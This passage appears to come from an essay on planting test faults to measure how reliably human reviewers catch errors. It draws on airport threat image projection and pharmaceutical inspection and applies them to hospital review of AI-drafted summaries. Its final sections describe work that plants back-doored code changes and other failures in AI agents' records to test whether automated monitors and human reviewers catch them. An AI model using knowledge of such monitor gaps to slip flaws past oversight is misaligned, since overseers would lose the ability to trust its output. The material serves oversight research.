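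Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected items. The software aimed to add an item to 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew the airport monitored them this way, but not which bags would contain a projected item. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

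Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests. They found a larger share of the projected items, apparently around 90% in the later years. Screeners who scored higher on projected items also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item for each standard deviation increase in score. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.31) in one set of data and none in another.

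Screeners weren't warned about either kind of test, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of knowing about one. Buser and colleagues suggest that projected items are easier to find, partly because some look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 screeners and 600 images from a large European airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because the bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found such items more easily, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that without it, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

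Odd-looking images therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the stored items, since the airport had to replace only some of them each year. The 79% also depends on how hard the testers made the covert tests. The odds of finding an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. Covert tests are closer to real work, but the detection rate they give still isn't the rate at which screeners would catch actual attackers.

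The same problems could arise with planted faults in AI drafts. Where the organisers plant a fault matters. At airports, about 45% of projected items looked artificial among loose belongings in a tray, compared with 7% inside bags. Similarly, an invented reference might stand out in a list of three but not in a list of thirty.

### How many planted items it takes to compare people

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many projected items an airport needs before it can compare screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, but decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8.

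| Reliability | Items per screener, first half-year | Items per screener, last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The numbers rose because most screeners eventually scored close to the maximum, which left little difference between them to measure. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest items when the average score approaches 90%.

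A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, gives the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test. The hospital's eight reviewers check 5,000 summaries a year, or 625 each. If the hospital planted a fault in 3% of them, each reviewer would see about 19 a year. Suppose 100 planted faults would give a reliability of 0.7, roughly as they did at the airport in its earlier years. Then k is 0.19, and the reliability of a year's results is about 0.3. Most of the difference between reviewers' scores would be luck, and the hospital would need more than five years of results to reach 0.7.

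The team as a whole would see 150 planted faults a year, 50 for each of the three failures. That is enough for the hospital to check every year whether the review step still catches about 90% of each.

Airports collect far more data than that, but their system counted the bags screeners rejected without recording why. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate. The hospital can avoid this by recording the reason for each flag.

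According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU allows airport screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over that period. The EU also requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate on projected items falls below a set threshold.

### Laboratory samples and defective vials

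Clinical laboratories in the United States have to process samples for which an outside body knows the correct results but has not disclosed them. Apollo Research cites this as a precedent for testing AI reviewers. But even without knowing the correct result, technicians may be able to tell from the packaging that a sample is a test. If so, they may repeat the measurement or give it to their best colleague, and the result then shows what the laboratory can do when it takes special care. A sample sent under an invented patient's name would give a better idea of its routine work.

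US rules have also long required individual tests for people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. The annual test has 10 slides, a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 90%. Ten slides are too few to measure someone's accuracy with much certainty. If each slide were marked right or wrong, someone who is right 80% of the time would still get at least nine right in 38% of attempts. The 38% figure is only a rough guide because the real scoring is stricter about serious misses.

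The qualification test for people who inspect injectable medicines is closer to the hospital's acceptance test. They check vials and syringes for particles, cracks and other defects. EU manufacturing rules for sterile medicines require them to requalify at least once a year, using samples from the manufacturer's own library of defects. The test has to take into account the worst conditions of the job, such as short inspection times, a fast production line and fatigue. The hospital could do the same by basing its time limit on a busy week instead of an average one.

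Even good inspectors sometimes reject a container on one inspection and pass it on another. In Julius Knapp's method, inspectors examine each container repeatedly, and a container counts as one that should be rejected if they reject it at least 70% of the time. A similar trial would help the hospital grade its planted faults by separating faults that reviewers catch reliably from those they catch only sometimes.

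### Planting errors in live AI review

The hospital could adapt the airport system to its AI drafts, but this is a proposal and needs a trial before anyone depends on it.

All reviewers should know that planted faults occur, roughly how often, and what the hospital does with the results. Only two organisers, who don't review drafts, should know which drafts contain the faults. They keep a register of every planted fault, with its location and the time it entered the queue. The ward doctors should also know about the scheme, because they and their patients would bear the harm if a planted fault escaped.

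To plant a fault, the organisers copy a real draft, change one passage and put the copy in the queue in place of the original. The software must automatically stop the copy from leaving the review system, whatever the reviewer decides, because an organiser who has to remember to withdraw each copy will eventually forget one. The organisers should test this block with harmless text before planting any faults. If a planted fault reaches a ward, they warn everyone who received it and stop planting until they know how it got out.

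Some precautions limit the damage if the block fails. The organisers should not plant failures in urgent summaries. To test whether reviewers catch output that exceeds the intended use, they can plant a recommendation with a correct dose, as in the example test. Reviewers should also know not to quote from a draft or discuss it with a ward before approving it.

As soon as the reviewer approves or returns the copy, the software shows her the fault that was planted in it. It then opens the original draft, which she has to review from the beginning because it may have a fault of its own.

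Reviewers need a different message when they flag something that wasn't planted. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet fictitious threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it projected nothing. A pharmacist who flags a suspicious reference could make the same mistake, so if the hospital didn't plant it, the software should display a message that the reference still needs checking. Sharing real faults that the team has caught would also remind reviewers that not every fault is a test.

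After a miss, an organiser should ask what the reviewer checked and whether she had the time and sources she needed. One miss needs only a short explanation. If she repeatedly misses the same failure, she should practise catching it and then take a longer test outside live work. If most of the team misses it, the hospital should change the procedure, for instance by making the reference search compulsory.

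Planting faults in 3% of drafts would raise the share of faulty drafts from 2% to about 5%. That increase alone may make reviewers more alert, as the extra displays did for the students searching for a T. This would help, but the measured detection rate would then apply only while the planting continues. If the hospital stops planting faults after a good year, its reviewers may start to miss more real ones.

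### When to test again

A new version of the AI system may make subtler mistakes than those in the old test, so a reviewer's earlier pass may no longer predict much about what they catch at work. The same applies if the system starts summarising a new kind of study, or if the hospital changes the statement of intended use. A new reference checker may also make the earlier pass less predictive, because reviewers may stop doing their own searches.

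Live planting is too slow to show the effect of such a change. At 50 faults a year for each failure, the hospital would need seven months to collect 29. It would do better to run a new test outside live work, using faults collected from the new version, before relying on the review step again. Between changes, a yearly test like the one inspectors of injectable medicines take seems a reasonable default, though no research on AI review supports a particular interval. Live planting can be used to check for decline between tests.

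### Deception, workload and punishment

Reviewers may object that the hospital is deceiving them. The general announcement partly answers this, because reviewers know the tests exist. A reviewer still spends several minutes searching for an article that her employer invented, and some will resent it. The hospital can limit the resentment by agreeing the rules with the team in advance and by telling the reviewer that a draft was a test immediately after she makes her decision. It should not plant faults secretly to avoid the argument, because reviewers who found out might start treating every odd draft as a trick.

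Reviewing 150 planted drafts at six minutes each adds only 15 hours a year, or about two hours per reviewer. Preparing the drafts takes much longer, because experts have to check each fault and the organisers can't reuse faults that reviewers remember. A small team that doesn't have time for this could plant only the most harmful failure, or rely on a yearly test.

Punitive use of the tests is harder to rule out. On an archived page, *Covert Testing*, the US Transportation Security Administration says such tests are meant to find weaknesses in training, procedures or technology, not to catch an officer who misses something. But Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on projected items. A hospital that did this with 19 planted faults per reviewer would mostly be rewarding luck. It would also encourage reviewers to flag nearly everything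 unless it also counted false alarms.

The hospital can't ignore a reviewer who misses every dose recommendation, so the results may have consequences for some reviewers. But it can promise that live results will lead only to help and a further test, and that it will base any decision about someone's job on a test long enough to support it.

### AI companies and medicine manufacturers

Apollo Research proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a back door, that get past both their automated monitors and human reviewers. A second measure would be how often people override flawed proposals from AI agents on major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

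Companies have begun to test the monitors in this way. Apollo Research has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. It reports that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors pass to them. Anthropic acknowledges it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

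The first proposed measure would need some refinement to show how well human reviewers perform. Apollo Research estimates that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches human safety review. Flaws scattered across all activity would therefore test almost only the monitors. To test the reviewers, a company would have to plant flaws in the cases that reach them. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records a week, so planting flaws in 3% of those would produce 29 flawed records in a little over four months.

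Regulators may begin to formally expect medicine manufacturers to monitor some reviewers. In 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on an AI annex to their manufacturing rules. The clause on human reviewers in PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies when an AI model informs an operator's decision and the company has therefore tested the model less thoroughly. The company should then monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". It should also keep records, and may have to review or test every output.

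This would have a limited effect on generative AI, because the draft excludes language models from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, it makes qualified staff responsible for checking that the output is suitable, and companies may consider its other principles. It sets no detection rate, time limit or retest interval for the operators. Under its rule on changes, a company has to consider whether a change calls for a new test of the model and justify any decision not to run one. A company could sensibly apply the same rule to its reviewers.

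The annex is not yet in force. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on it, and EMA (2026) expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. It was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to consultant Sachin Bhandari's Pharmaceutical Online column, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The exclusion of language models may also change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the notice for a workshop in June and July, reports some support for allowing them. The agency asked experts what human oversight would still be necessary if companies added automatic safeguards, and whether that oversight would be sufficient.

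Bhandari also describes a failure that planting faults in single drafts would not have revealed. A manufacturer used an AI tool to rate the risk of production problems, and its quality team approved each rating. Every rating looked plausible, but when the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site had never received a high rating, although some of its problems deserved one. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, so the words the tool associated with high risk seldom appeared. The hospital's summaries could go wrong in a similar way, for example by favouring studies with positive results. Its reviewers could pass every test on single drafts and still not notice, unless someone regularly compared a few hundred summaries with the studies the system had left out.
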